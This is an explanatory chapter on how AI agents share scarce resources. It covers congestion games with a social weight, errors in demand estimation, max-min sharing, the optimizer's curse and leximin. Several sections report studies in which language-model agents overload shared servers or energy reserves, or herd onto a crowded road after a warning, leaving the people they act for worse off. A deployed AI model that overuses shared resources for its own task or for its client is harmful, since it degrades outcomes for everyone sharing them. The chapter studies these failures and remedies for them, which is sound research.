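An assistant can ask Wen what one slot is worth to her, but it often cannot ask everyone who uses a shared resource. If several agents decide at the same time how much to take, each has to estimate the others' demand. Individually reasonable requests can add up to more than the resource can supply. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach and gives the example of five AI services (images, text, video, code and voice) sharing one server. The services could divide the server's capacity in a way that lets the group do its work, but they can overload it if each requests what is best for its own task.

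### A model of congestion

Mumcu and Yilmaz study the problem with a simple game. Each of n agents requests an amount xᵢ of a resource, up to a fixed maximum. X is the sum of all requests (the *load*), and C is the resource's capacity. Agent i's reward is

Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

The agent gains one point for every unit it requests. Once the load exceeds capacity, the group loses β points for each excess unit, and all n agents share this loss equally. β measures how severe congestion is and is always above 1. It is unrelated to the β that measures how consistently people choose.

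The main experiment uses five agents, a capacity of 20 and β = 1.6. If every agent requests 4 units, the resource is exactly full and each gets 4 points. If one agent requests 5 instead, the excess unit lowers every agent's score by 0.32 points. The agent that requested 5 still gains 0.68 points overall, while the other four lose a total of 1.28. If all five agents request 5, the load rises to 25 and each gets 3.4 points, less than when each requested 4.

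An agent gains from taking an extra unit whenever β is below n, however overloaded the resource already is, so selfish agents all request the maximum. This is a version of the *tragedy of the commons*, which Garrett Hardin described in 1968.

### How much social weight prevents overload?

The socially weighted objective can remove this incentive, because it makes the agent consider the average reward as well as its own. To find out how large the social weight λ has to be, consider what one more unit does when the resource is already full:

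1. The agent's own reward changes by 1 − β/n, which is +0.68 in the example.
2. The group's total reward changes by 1 − β, so the average changes by (1 − β)/n, which is −0.12.
3. The agent's objective therefore changes by (1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n.
4. The extra unit doesn't pay if this is zero or less. Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives n − β − λ(n − 1) ≤ 0.
5. The condition therefore holds if λ is at least λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1).

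For five agents, λ* is 0.85 at β = 1.6 and 0.5 at β = 3. When congestion is more severe, each agent already bears more of the harm it causes, so it needs less concern for others. Larger groups need more concern, because with 100 agents and β = 1.6, each agent bears only a hundredth of the harm from congestion, and λ* rises to 0.994. A designer therefore has to know roughly how many agents there are. A weight of 0.85 is enough for five agents, but if five more join, λ* rises to 0.93 and agents again benefit from overloading the resource.

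While total requests are below capacity, an agent always gains by requesting another unit. Agents with a λ above the threshold therefore keep raising their requests until the resource is full, and then stop. But the threshold does not determine how the resource is divided among them. Requests of (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) and (16, 1, 1, 1, 1) both add up to 20, and in neither case would any agent gain by changing its request.

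### Predicting the others' requests

To know whether the resource is about to be full, each agent needs to predict what the others will request. Mumcu and Yilmaz use an *exponential moving average*, which updates an estimate μ (mu) after every round:

new μ = (1 − α) · old μ + α · (average request in the last round)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the agent discards old information. At α = 0.5, an agent that expected requests of 4 and then saw an average of 5 now expects 4.5. It therefore predicts that its four colleagues will take 18 units in total, so a request of 2 would use up the remaining capacity.

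The agent uses this prediction to score each request it is considering. For the group score, it predicts the load and calculates the group's total reward at that load. It then divides this total by a fixed reference value, such as the capacity, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The agent's own score is its request divided by the maximum request. It weights the two scores by λ as usual.

A language model helps propose the candidates, but a formula calculates the group score. The experiment therefore tests whether the rule works when the designer already knows how congestion affects everyone. It does not test whether a language model can judge how an action affects others, an ability an agent would need if it had no such formula.

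Mumcu and Yilmaz ran the game for 20 steps with five small language models, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At β = 1.6, the resource was overloaded most of the time when λ was low, and overload fell sharply as λ approached 0.85. With some models it fell gradually, while with others it stayed near its maximum until just before the threshold. The group's welfare improved most over the same range, so overload did not fall just because the agents were requesting very little. They tested β = 3 with only one model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and found that overload was persistent below λ = 0.5 and absent at or above it.

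These results support the existence of a threshold more strongly than its exact formula. In the experiment, an agent's own score leaves out its share of the congestion cost, so the calculation above no longer applies exactly. If the reference value is the capacity, an extra unit stops being worthwhile when λ reaches C / (C + (β − 1) · maximum request). With a maximum of 10, that is 0.77 at β = 1.6 and 0.5 at β = 3, and no single maximum gives both 0.85 and 0.5 at those values of β.

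Cutting off the group score at 0 can also hide severe overload. At β = 3, the group's total reward reaches zero at a load of 30. If an agent expects the load to stay above 30 whatever it does, it would give every candidate a group score of 0 and therefore request the maximum at any λ below 1.

Mumcu and Yilmaz consider reliance on estimated demand a key limitation. They expect λ to stabilise the group less well if the estimate is noisy or late. They also point out that load is harder to measure in open-ended work, such as a debate between language models.

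### What a wrong estimate costs

Mumcu and Yilmaz did not measure how much harm wrong estimates do, so the figures below are calculated from their formulas for simple cases. The calculations assume that λ is above the threshold, so each agent tries to fill the resource exactly, and that an agent may request as much as it needs to do so.

Suppose four of the five agents request 4 units each, and the fifth tries to fill the remaining space:

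| Fifth agent's estimate of each other request | Its own request | Load | Group welfare at β = 1.6 | Group welfare at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (too low) | 8 | 24 | 17.6 | 12 |
| 4 (correct) | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 (too high) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The group loses one point for each unused unit and β − 1 points for each excess unit. Overestimating demand is therefore the worse mistake when β is below 2, and underestimating it is worse when β is above 2. At β = 1.6, leaving capacity idle does more harm than overloading the resource by the same amount.

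The two errors also harm different agents. An agent that underestimates demand at β = 1.6 gets 6.72 points, and the others get 2.72 each. It does better than it would have with a correct estimate, so it cannot discover the error from its own reward. An agent that overestimates demand gets nothing, while the others still get 4 each.

The moving average has a built-in error of this kind because it includes the agent's own requests. Suppose one agent has been requesting 8 units and each of the other four has been requesting 3. The average is 4, so after several such rounds the first agent expects the others to take 16 units instead of 12. It cuts its request from 8 to 4 and leaves 4 units idle. Each of the other agents also expects the rest of the group to take 16 units, but the rest actually takes 17.

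Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest an optional safety margin, which makes the agent treat the capacity as slightly smaller than it is. The margin helps only when congestion is severe, meaning β is high. Suppose the fifth agent is equally likely to underestimate or overestimate each colleague's demand by 1. Without a margin, expected welfare is 16.8 at β = 1.6 and 14 at β = 3. If the agent instead aims for a load of 16 rather than 20, and can free capacity it already holds when its estimate is too high, the load is 20 or 12 and expected welfare is 16 at either value of β.

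Groups of AI agents can overload a shared resource, but *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports underuse, which matters most where idle capacity is expensive.

The game also assumes that capacity is the same in every round, whatever happened before. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents with their own electricity needs draw on a shared energy reserve that renews over time. Taking too much now leaves less for later, so an underestimate of demand can keep harming the group after everyone has corrected it. The agents had no explicit instruction to preserve the reserve, and the study describes their overuse as self-defeating.

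### Correct estimates can still cause overload

Now suppose that all five agents requested 3.6 units in the last round and all remember this correctly. The load was 18, which left 2 units spare. Each agent expects the other four to take 14.4 units again, so it requests the remaining 5.6. The load rises to 28 because no agent allowed for the others requesting the same spare units, and welfare falls from 18 to 15.2 at β = 1.6.

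The result depends on α. At α = 0.2, each agent's estimate moves from 3.6 to the correct value of 4, and everyone then requests 4. At α = 0.5, the estimate overshoots to 4.6 and the agents cut their requests to 1.6, so the load goes from 28 to 8 and then to 38. In this version of the game, the swings die out only if α is below 2/n, which is 0.4 for five agents. For 100 agents, α has to be below 0.02, which would make the agents very slow to notice a real change in demand.

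A simple remedy is for each agent to take only its share of the gap. With 2 units to spare and five agents, each would add 0.4 and reach 4. But each agent must know how many agents share the resource and that the others follow the same rule.

### Shared information and crowding among language models

Experiments with language models have produced similar swings. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all using the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. The travel time on a road is 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents using it, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly. If each agent tossed a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes.

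| Information each agent received, besides its own recent trips | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

Without a report, almost every agent changed roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads. This resembles the five agents who all fill the same gap. When the agents received only the tip, slightly more than half followed it, and the roads were nearly balanced.

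The agents did the opposite of what was predicted in the warning. About 96% of them stayed on the crowded road, apparently because they expected everyone else to take the less crowded one. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching alone, but the agents rarely switched. When Ezaki and colleagues extended the game to 100 rounds, all ten groups that received the warning were still stuck in this pattern.

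In a sample of 2,750 written explanations from one of these groups, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or causing crowds. Such explanations are not always reliable, but these fit the results, in which agents with the same model and forecast make the same prediction and so prevent it from coming true.

Giving the warning to only some of the agents worked much better than giving it to all of them. In groups of 20, travel time was 71 minutes when everyone received yesterday's travel times, 65 minutes when 5 agents received the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. Travel time fell with 5 warned agents because those who avoided the quieter road balanced those who rushed to it.

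The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the quieter road more often, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their travel times, respectively. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced its travel time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, took 92.4 minutes at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip. A designer therefore cannot count on a newer model or more reasoning to solve the problem. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

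Ezaki and colleagues ran the same game with 240 people in groups of 20. Travel time was about 62 minutes whether people received yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning. The people differed more from one another than the agents did. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced.

Another 240 people played in groups that included agents, and everyone received the warning. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. The overall average of 71 minutes was better than the 96 minutes of all-agent groups, but nearly all the remaining delay fell on the agents. If the agents had been acting for clients, those clients would have done worse than the people who chose for themselves.

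### Seeing what individual agents did

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested whether agents coordinate better when they can see one another's choices. They used ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5, in a congestion game where each agent either goes to a bar or stays at home. Going is worth 10 points if at most six agents attend and −2 otherwise, while staying at home is always worth 1. After each round, every agent learned the total attendance, and some could also see what particular agents had chosen.

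Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, the group's welfare was 192 when no agent could see individual choices and 125 when every agent could see everyone's. The agents tended to do the opposite of what they had seen others do, so wider visibility made more of them switch their choices at the same time.

Even the better result was poor. Under the game's payoffs, an ideal group would score about 821, and a group whose members each tossed a coin would average about 510. If all ten had stayed home every time, they would have scored 128, slightly more than they did with full information.

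Ilami and Heydari also tested three games in which copying others tends to help the group. Seeing more of others' choices clearly improved welfare in two of them and made no significant difference in the third. Their evidence about congestion comes from one model and one game, and they adjusted the game's settings in advance so that attendance would swing. It shows that extra information can make congestion worse, but not how often this happens.

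### Choosing at random

Agents may be able to avoid moving together by choosing at random, since coin tosses would have done better than the agents in both games. For small systems with fixed capacity and no communication, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recommends that each of N agents use the resource with probability C/N, where C is the number of agents it can serve at once.

With four agents and room for two, each agent independently tries to use the resource with probability 1/2, so three or more try to use it 31.25% of the time. In the experiments, groups of larger language models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller ones 53.8%. The runs differed in more than model size, so they do not establish that larger models are worse at sharing.

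If overload is dangerous, a 31.25% chance of it may still be far too high. If each agent used the resource with probability 1/4, the chance would fall to about 5%, but on average only one agent would use the resource instead of two. The agents also need to know C and N to calculate the probability. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents have to decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing either number.

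### Protecting the worst-off agent

Avoiding overload does not ensure a fair division, so a designer may want to replace the average in the agents' objective with the lowest reward in the group. Mumcu and Yilmaz do not study this version, but the same kind of calculation shows its effect.

Suppose the resource is full and all agents are equally well off. If one takes another unit, its own reward rises by 1 − β/n, while everyone else's falls by β/n, so the lowest reward falls by β/n. The extra unit does not pay if

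(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) − λβ/n ≤ 0

This simplifies to λ ≥ (n − β)/n, or 0.68 for five agents at β = 1.6. The threshold is lower than the 0.85 needed with the average because the agent's own payoff no longer counts toward the group's welfare.

However, if one agent is strictly worse off than the rest, the lowest reward is its own, so taking another unit raises both parts of its objective as long as β is below n. It keeps taking more at any λ, even λ = 1, until it catches up with the next worst-off agent.

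Suppose one agent requests 2 and each of the other four requests 4.5, which fills the resource exactly. If the first agent raises its request to 4.5, the load rises to 22.5 and all five agents get 3.7 points. The lowest reward rises from 2 to 3.7, but total welfare falls from 20 to 18.5.

The agents then stay in this state. Everyone would get 4 points if they all cut their requests to 4, but an agent that does so alone becomes the worst-off and lowers the group's minimum. With average welfare and a λ above 0.85, a single agent would have a reason to cut its request until the overload ended. Using the minimum as the measure of welfare can therefore protect the worst-off but let congestion persist, unless something coordinates the agents.

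### Max-min sharing

One way to coordinate them is to let a single allocator divide the resource. *Max-min sharing* gives everyone the same amount except those who need less, and passes on whatever they do not need. Suppose the shared computer is free for 12 hours tonight, and Wen can use 2 of them, Tomas 5 and Rosa 9. The assistant proceeds as follows:

1. An equal share would be 4 hours each. Wen needs only 2, so she gets 2.
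2. This leaves 10 hours for Tomas and Rosa, or 5 each. Tomas needs exactly 5, so he gets them.
3. Rosa gets the remaining 5 hours.

Giving everyone 4 hours would have left 2 of Wen's hours idle while Tomas was an hour short. Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness*, prove that max-min sharing leaves nothing idle that someone could use. They also prove that it is fair, in the sense that everybody does at least as well as they would with a fixed share of their own, and that nobody gains by lying about how much they need. If Rosa asks for 12 hours instead of 9, she still gets 5, and if Tomas asks for only 4, he loses an hour that he needs.

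The rule can also give people unequal shares, for example if one research group paid for more of the computer. It assumes only that each person prefers more hours until they have enough, so, like Nash welfare in the irrigation example, it cannot give Wen priority on a night when her hours matter far more than anyone else's.

### Learning demands that users do not know

Max-min sharing assumes that people know how much they need, but often they know only the result they want. In one example from Kandasamy and colleagues, teams in an organisation run web services on shared machines, and each wants 95% of its users' queries answered on time. A team may not know how much computing power this takes. If it asks for too little, it misses its target, and if it asks for too much, it takes resources another team could have used.

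In Kandasamy and colleagues' method, the allocator learns how much computing power each team needs. At the start of each round, every team reports how many queries it expects. The allocator divides the machines, and each team then reports how well its service performed. From these reports, the allocator estimates how much computing power each team needs per query, and multiplies this by the number of queries the team expects to predict its demand.

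In the simplest case, the feedback is exact. Suppose the assistant knows only that Wen's job needs between 0 and 8 hours. It gives her 4 hours one night, and the job finishes. The job also finishes on a later night with 2 hours, but not on a third night with 1 hour. The assistant now knows that the job needs more than 1 hour and at most 2. Each test halves the range, so a few nights are enough for a good estimate.

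But on the night when Wen had only 1 hour, she got less than both her need and her equal share of 4. The allocator may have to give someone too little now and then to find out whether they need less than their share. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker form of fairness in this case, in which the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Between tests, the allocator uses the highest demand consistent with its data. Suppose its upper limits for Wen, Tomas and Rosa are 3, 6 and 10 hours, but they need 2, 5 and 9. Max-min sharing then gives them 3, 4.5 and 4.5 hours. One of Wen's hours is wasted and Tomas is half an hour short, but everyone gets either what they need or more than an equal share. If the allocator had instead underestimated Wen's demand as 1 hour, she would have received only 1 of the 2 hours she needs.

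Upper limits also encourage honesty. People might exaggerate their needs because they fear that the allocator will underestimate them, and an allocator that never underestimates needs removes that fear. However, some of the resource then goes to people who do not need it.

Stronger protection against lying slows learning. The table shows how total waste grows over T rounds, leaving out minor factors. Waste means resources that lie idle, or go to people who cannot use them, while others still need more.

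| Feedback | Protection against lying | Growth of total waste |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Lying never helps | √T |
| Exact | Total gain from lying stays below a fixed limit | log T |
| Exact | None | Stops growing |
| Noisy, with a known type of performance curve | Lying almost certainly never helps | T^(2/3) |
| Noisy, with a known type of performance curve | Average gain shrinks to zero if others are honest | √T |
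| Noisy, with an unknown performance curve | Average gain shrinks to zero | T^(2/3) |
| Noisy, with an unknown performance curve | None | √T |

If total waste grows as √T, a hundred times as many rounds produce ten times as much waste, so the waste per round falls to a tenth. If it grows as T^(2/3), the waste per round falls to about a fifth. The strictest method for exact feedback tests amounts in a fixed order, so nobody's reports can influence which amounts the allocator tries next. This makes the method slow, because the allocator cannot use earlier answers to choose a more informative test.

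Some demands never become known, but this does little harm. Rosa gets 5 hours tonight whether she needs 9 or 90, so the assistant can divide the night correctly without knowing which. It needs accurate estimates mainly for people with small demands, because their demands determine how much is left for everyone else. When feedback is noisy and the shape of the performance curve is unknown, the method also requires performance to change clearly around the target. If performance levels off there, the assistant cannot tell from the data how much time is just enough.

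In simulated web services with 5, 10 and 15 users, fixed shares kept wasting resources at the same rate, as expected. Among methods with the same type of feedback, those with weaker protection against lying wasted less, which also agrees with the theory.

Ordinary max-min sharing doesn't take past use into account. Wen may use only 2 of her 4 hours every night for a month and still get no extra time on the night she needs 8. *Credit Fairness* (2026) proposes a mechanism called LendRecoup that records how much time users lend and borrow. Each user is guaranteed their full share when they need it, minus any time they owe. If Tomas owes 3 hours, he can count on only 1 of his 4 hours tonight.

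## How do estimation errors change the decision?

An agent that observes behaviour, asks questions and tracks requests will still get some people's utilities wrong. The welfare function determines how much an *estimation error*, the gap between an estimate and the true value, affects the agent's choice. Errors that don't change the choice when the agent maximises the sum of utilities can change it when the agent maximises the minimum.

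### Random errors

Suppose an assistant serves 100 people and is considering a new schedule that would give each of them a utility of 10. It knows that the current schedule gives everyone 7, but it has to estimate each person's utility under the new one. Its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 8 and 12.

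| Welfare function | Typical estimate for the new schedule | Current schedule | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.0 | 7 | New |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 9.8 | 7 | New |
| Power mean with p = −3 | 9.1 | 7 | New |
| Minimum | 5.0 | 7 | Current |

Most of the errors cancel out in the average, which is typically off by about 0.2 (its standard deviation is 2/√100). But the lowest of 100 estimates is usually about 5 points too low, or 2.5 times the standard deviation of a single estimate. An assistant that uses the estimated minimum therefore almost always keeps the current schedule, which is 3 points worse for everyone. It would switch only if all 100 estimates were above 7, which happens about one time in a thousand.

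As a group grows, the estimate of its average welfare becomes more accurate, but the estimate of its minimum becomes less accurate. With 10,000 people, the typical error in the average falls to 0.02, while the estimated minimum itself falls to about 2.3.

The assistant picks the wrong schedule because it knows one schedule better than the other. If it estimated both with the same kind of error, the estimated minimums would be about 5 for the new schedule and 2 for the other, and it would usually pick the new one. Maximising an estimated minimum is therefore biased against unfamiliar options. The agent can correct for this bias if it knows how large its errors are, but it must then decide whether to maximise the expected value of the lowest utility or the lowest of the individuals' expected utilities.

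The estimated minimum is more reliable when the size of the errors is limited. If every estimate is within 1 point of the truth, the estimated minimum is within 1 point of the true minimum. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for the second-lowest utility, the third-lowest and so on. The average can also be off by as much as 1 point, if all the estimates are 1 point too high or all are 1 point too low.

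### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging reduces error only if the errors are at least partly independent. Suppose half of the variance in the example comes from one mistake that affects all 100 estimates equally, such as overestimating the speed of the computer. The error in the average then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 0.2, and it would still be about 1.4 with a million people. An agent that asks a language model to rate everyone's welfare risks this kind of error, because the model may misjudge everybody in the same way.

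A shared error can make every welfare function choose the wrong option. Suppose the current schedule gives everyone 7 and the new one would give everyone 5. If the assistant overestimates the new schedule by 4 points for each person, all the rules in the table will select it. If the assistant overestimates both schedules by the same amount, the sum and the minimum still rank them correctly. Nash welfare may rank them incorrectly when people's utilities differ, just as adding 5 to everyone's utilities changed its choice among the yearly plans.

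### Estimates of zero

If the assistant estimates that a schedule gives 99 people a utility of 10 and one person 0, the average is 9.9 but the product is 0. Under Nash welfare, it would then prefer a schedule that gives everyone 0.01. Estimates of zero or below are common when people's true utilities are not far above zero. If everyone's true utility were 4 and the errors still had a standard deviation of 2, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 estimates was zero or negative.

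Researchers who evaluate search engines have the same problem, because a system that fails completely on one query has a geometric mean of 0. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) describes a common remedy, which is to raise any score below a small floor, such as 0.00001, to that floor. In a small group, the choice of floor strongly affects the geometric mean. For three people with utilities of 10, 10 and 0, a floor of 0.00001 gives a geometric mean of 0.1, while a floor of 0.1 gives 2.2.

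Zeros also make the minimum uninformative. When Diaz compared the entries in a 2021 search competition by their worst results, 83% were tied. Leximin can break these ties, but it still depends on individual estimates. Diaz therefore suggests *smoothed leximin*, which sorts the utilities and compares averages of k neighbouring values, starting with the lowest. This is the same as ordinary leximin when k = 1, and the same as comparing group averages when k is the size of the group.

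In the example with 100 people, the lowest 10 estimates average about 6.5, so the assistant would still keep the current schedule. The lowest 30 average about 7.7, so it would select the new one. But averaging over more people can hide a real problem. If one person would have 0 under the new schedule and everyone else 10, the lowest 30 true utilities would average 9.7.

### Systematic errors

Some errors always point in the same direction for the same people. For example, an assistant that assumes everyone chooses equally consistently will underestimate how much outcomes matter to erratic choosers. Suppose it halves all of Tomas's and Wen's utilities for the three nightly schedules:

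| Welfare function | Choice with correct utilities | Choice with Tomas's and Wen's utilities halved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Rosa last (24) | Short jobs first (15) |
| Product | Rosa last (400) | Rosa last (100) |
| Minimum | Short jobs first (6) | Rosa last (4) |

If the assistant maximizes the sum of utilities, this error halves the weight given to Tomas and Wen, so the choice shifts towards what suits Rosa. If the assistant maximizes the minimum utility, the error makes Tomas and Wen look worse off than they are, so the assistant gives them more than it should. The error doesn't affect the choice under Nash welfare, because changing the unit of a person's utility never does.

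Overestimates are more dangerous under the minimum. Suppose Wen rarely complains, so the assistant estimates her utility under the yearly plan X at 7 instead of 1. The lowest estimated utilities for X, Y and Z are then 7, 3 and 4. Because of this error, a maximin assistant selects X, the plan that actually leaves the worst-off person with the least. The error also changes the choice under Nash welfare from Y to X, while the sum selects X with or without it. In general, an error in one person's utility changes the average by the size of the error divided by the number of people, but it can change the minimum by the full amount.

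Errors of scale also matter when each person has their own agent. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study agents that act for people and also have to cooperate with one another. Even if every agent ranks outcomes as its user does and the agents cooperate perfectly, the result is guaranteed only to be Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To guarantee the highest total welfare, Sourbut and colleagues also require the ratio between a user's scale and their agent's scale to be the same for everyone. If Wen's agent records her utilities at half their true size while the others are accurate, the agents can cooperate perfectly and still give her welfare half the weight they give everyone else's.

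### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the resulting disappointment can be substantial even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0 and the agent estimates each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the agent expects an average of 0.85 more than it gets.

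The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. The following figures are for three options with equally spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Because of a simulation error, the original article reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

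The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good options, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high. The estimated minimum in the example with 100 people is low for a similar reason. The lowest of many estimates tends to belong to someone whose welfare the agent has underestimated.

The agent may have chosen well even if the result is disappointing. If all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The curse affects the decision when some estimates are less reliable than others, because estimates with larger errors are more likely to be very high. An agent that maximises the estimated sum therefore tends to favour options it knows little about, whereas one that maximises the estimated minimum tends to avoid them.

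Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the agent expected before it saw the evidence. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + k · (estimate − prior mean)

where k = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance). The less reliable the estimate, the closer k is to 0 and the more the estimate *shrinks* towards the prior mean.

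Suppose the average welfare of schedules like these is usually around 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The assistant estimates schedule A at 9 with a standard error of 4, and schedule B at 7 with a standard error of 1. For A, k is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so its estimate shrinks to 5.8. For B, k is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its estimate shrinks only to 6.6, and the assistant now chooses B. If its prior is right, the welfare of the schedule it chooses will no longer fall below its estimate on average.

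### What shrinking does to unusual people

The agent can apply the same method to individuals and learn the prior from the group's data. In the example with 100 people, errors alone would explain the variation in the estimates. The assistant can therefore conclude that everyone's true utility is about the same and shrink all the estimates to about 10. Even a maximin assistant would then choose the new schedule.

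Now suppose the new schedule would leave one person, Ana, with 2 and give the other 99 people 10. The true utilities have an average of 9.92 and a variance of about 0.63, so k is 0.63/(0.63 + 4), or about 0.14. If the assistant correctly estimates Ana's utility at 2, shrinking raises the estimate to 8.8. A maximin assistant would have rejected the new schedule on the original estimates, but after shrinking it chooses the new schedule over the current 7. Shrinking prevents a false alarm when everyone is alike, but here it hides the low utility of the person maximin is meant to protect.

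The mistake comes from the shape of the prior. Under a bell curve this narrow, someone as badly off as Ana is almost impossible, so the assistant treats her low estimate as an error. Suppose it instead expects 1% of people to have 2 and the rest to have 10. An estimate of 2 then implies a 97% chance that the person is badly off, and the assistant raises the estimate only to 2.3. It would raise an estimate of 5 to 9.4, because that estimate is more likely to be an error about someone who is well off.

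Statisticians face a similar problem when companies run many online experiments and pick the most successful. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) note that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after such selection. They reduce this sensitivity by varying the amount of shrinkage between experiments. In simulations and tests at Meta, their method removed more bias than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The tests involved experiments rather than people, so they do not show how well the method would protect someone like Ana.

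*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* makes the more basic objection that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. An assistant that has never served a group like this one has little basis for saying that 1% of the group's members are badly off. It may do better to contact the people with the lowest welfare estimates before adjusting those estimates.

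### When does an error flip a socially weighted choice?

An agent with a social weight λ also compares the group's estimated welfare with its own score. Suppose it is choosing between options A and B:

- s is how much higher its own score is with A than with B;
- w is how much higher average group welfare is with A than with B;
- e is the error in its estimate of w.

The true advantage of A is (1 − λ)s + λw, but the agent calculates (1 − λ)s + λ(w + e). The error flips the choice if one of these is positive and the other is negative. For this to happen, the error must favour the wrong option and satisfy

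|e| > |w + s(1 − λ)/λ|

Suppose A raises the agent's own score by 2 and lowers average group welfare by 1, but the agent thinks it lowers welfare by 2.5. Then s = 2, w = −1 and e = −1.5.

| λ | True advantage of A | Estimated advantage of A | Does the choice flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Yes, from A to B |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | No |

The error changes the choice only if λ is between about 0.44 and 0.67. Below that range, the agent's own score determines the choice, and above it, B is the right choice even without the error. An error of +1.5 would make A look better for the group and change the choice for every λ above 0.67.

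A flip lowers the agent's own objective by at most λ|e|. At λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.75 and the actual loss is 0.5. The group is better off with B, but the agent has sacrificed more of its task than the designer intended.

### Do poor estimates justify a lower λ?

Because the possible loss is proportional to λ, a designer who distrusts the welfare estimates may want to reduce λ. At λ = 0, errors about the group cannot change the decision, but only because the agent ignores the group, which may be a much larger mistake.

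Suppose the designer thinks λ = 0.5 is the right balance between the task and the group, and A would lower average group welfare by 4 instead of 1. With λ = 0.5 and a correct estimate, A's advantage over B is 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent rightly chooses B. If the designer had reduced λ to 0.2 as a precaution, A's advantage would be 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the agent would choose A and harm the group despite its correct estimate.

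Shrinking the estimate addresses the problem more directly. Suppose the agent has no reason to expect either option to be better for the group, and the reliability of its estimate gives k = 0.5. The estimated welfare gap then shrinks from −2.5 to −1.25. At λ = 0.5, A scores 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and the agent correctly chooses it. This has the same effect as using the original estimate with λ = 1/3, so a poor estimate can justify acting as if λ were lower. Unlike a permanent reduction in λ, the adjustment disappears when the agent has better evidence.

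The argument depends on the prior. If actions like A usually lower group welfare by 5, an unreliable estimate of no harm should be adjusted toward that average, to −2.5, and the agent should choose B. Reducing λ would have the opposite effect. In the congestion game, an agent whose λ falls below the threshold goes back to overloading the resource, whatever the reason for the reduction. Shrinking also does not correct a systematic error. If the agent consistently underestimates harm to Wen, the designer should correct those estimates, because reducing λ would make her interests count even less.

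### Leximin with small errors

Tiny differences in utility can change which option leximin selects. In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, who call the rule leximax, one option gives two groups utilities of 0 and 1, and another gives them 0.01 each. Leximin selects the second option, but an error of 0.01 could make the first look at least as good.

If an agent ignores small differences to allow for estimation errors, its pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose it compares options by their lower utility, but uses the higher utility when the lower ones differ by 0.04 or less. It has four options, (0, 0.74), (0.02, 0.66), (0.04, 0.58) and (0.06, 0.50). Each of the first three beats the next one, because their lower utilities differ by only 0.02 and its higher utility is greater by 0.08. But the last option beats the first, because its lower utility is greater by 0.06.

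Henzinger and colleagues avoid the circle by eliminating options in stages. The agent keeps every option whose lowest utility is within a tolerance ε (epsilon) of the best one. Among those, it keeps the options whose second-lowest utility is within ε of the best, and so on. At least one option always remains.

A small error can still change this method's choice when an option is near the edge of the tolerance. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the options are (0.1, 0.2), (0.1005, 0.8) and (0.15, 0.2). All three pass the first stage because their lowest utilities are at least 0.1, and the agent chooses the second because it gives the better-off group 0.8. If the agent underestimates 0.1005 as 0.0995, an error of 0.001, it eliminates that option at the first stage and chooses one that gives the better-off group only 0.2.

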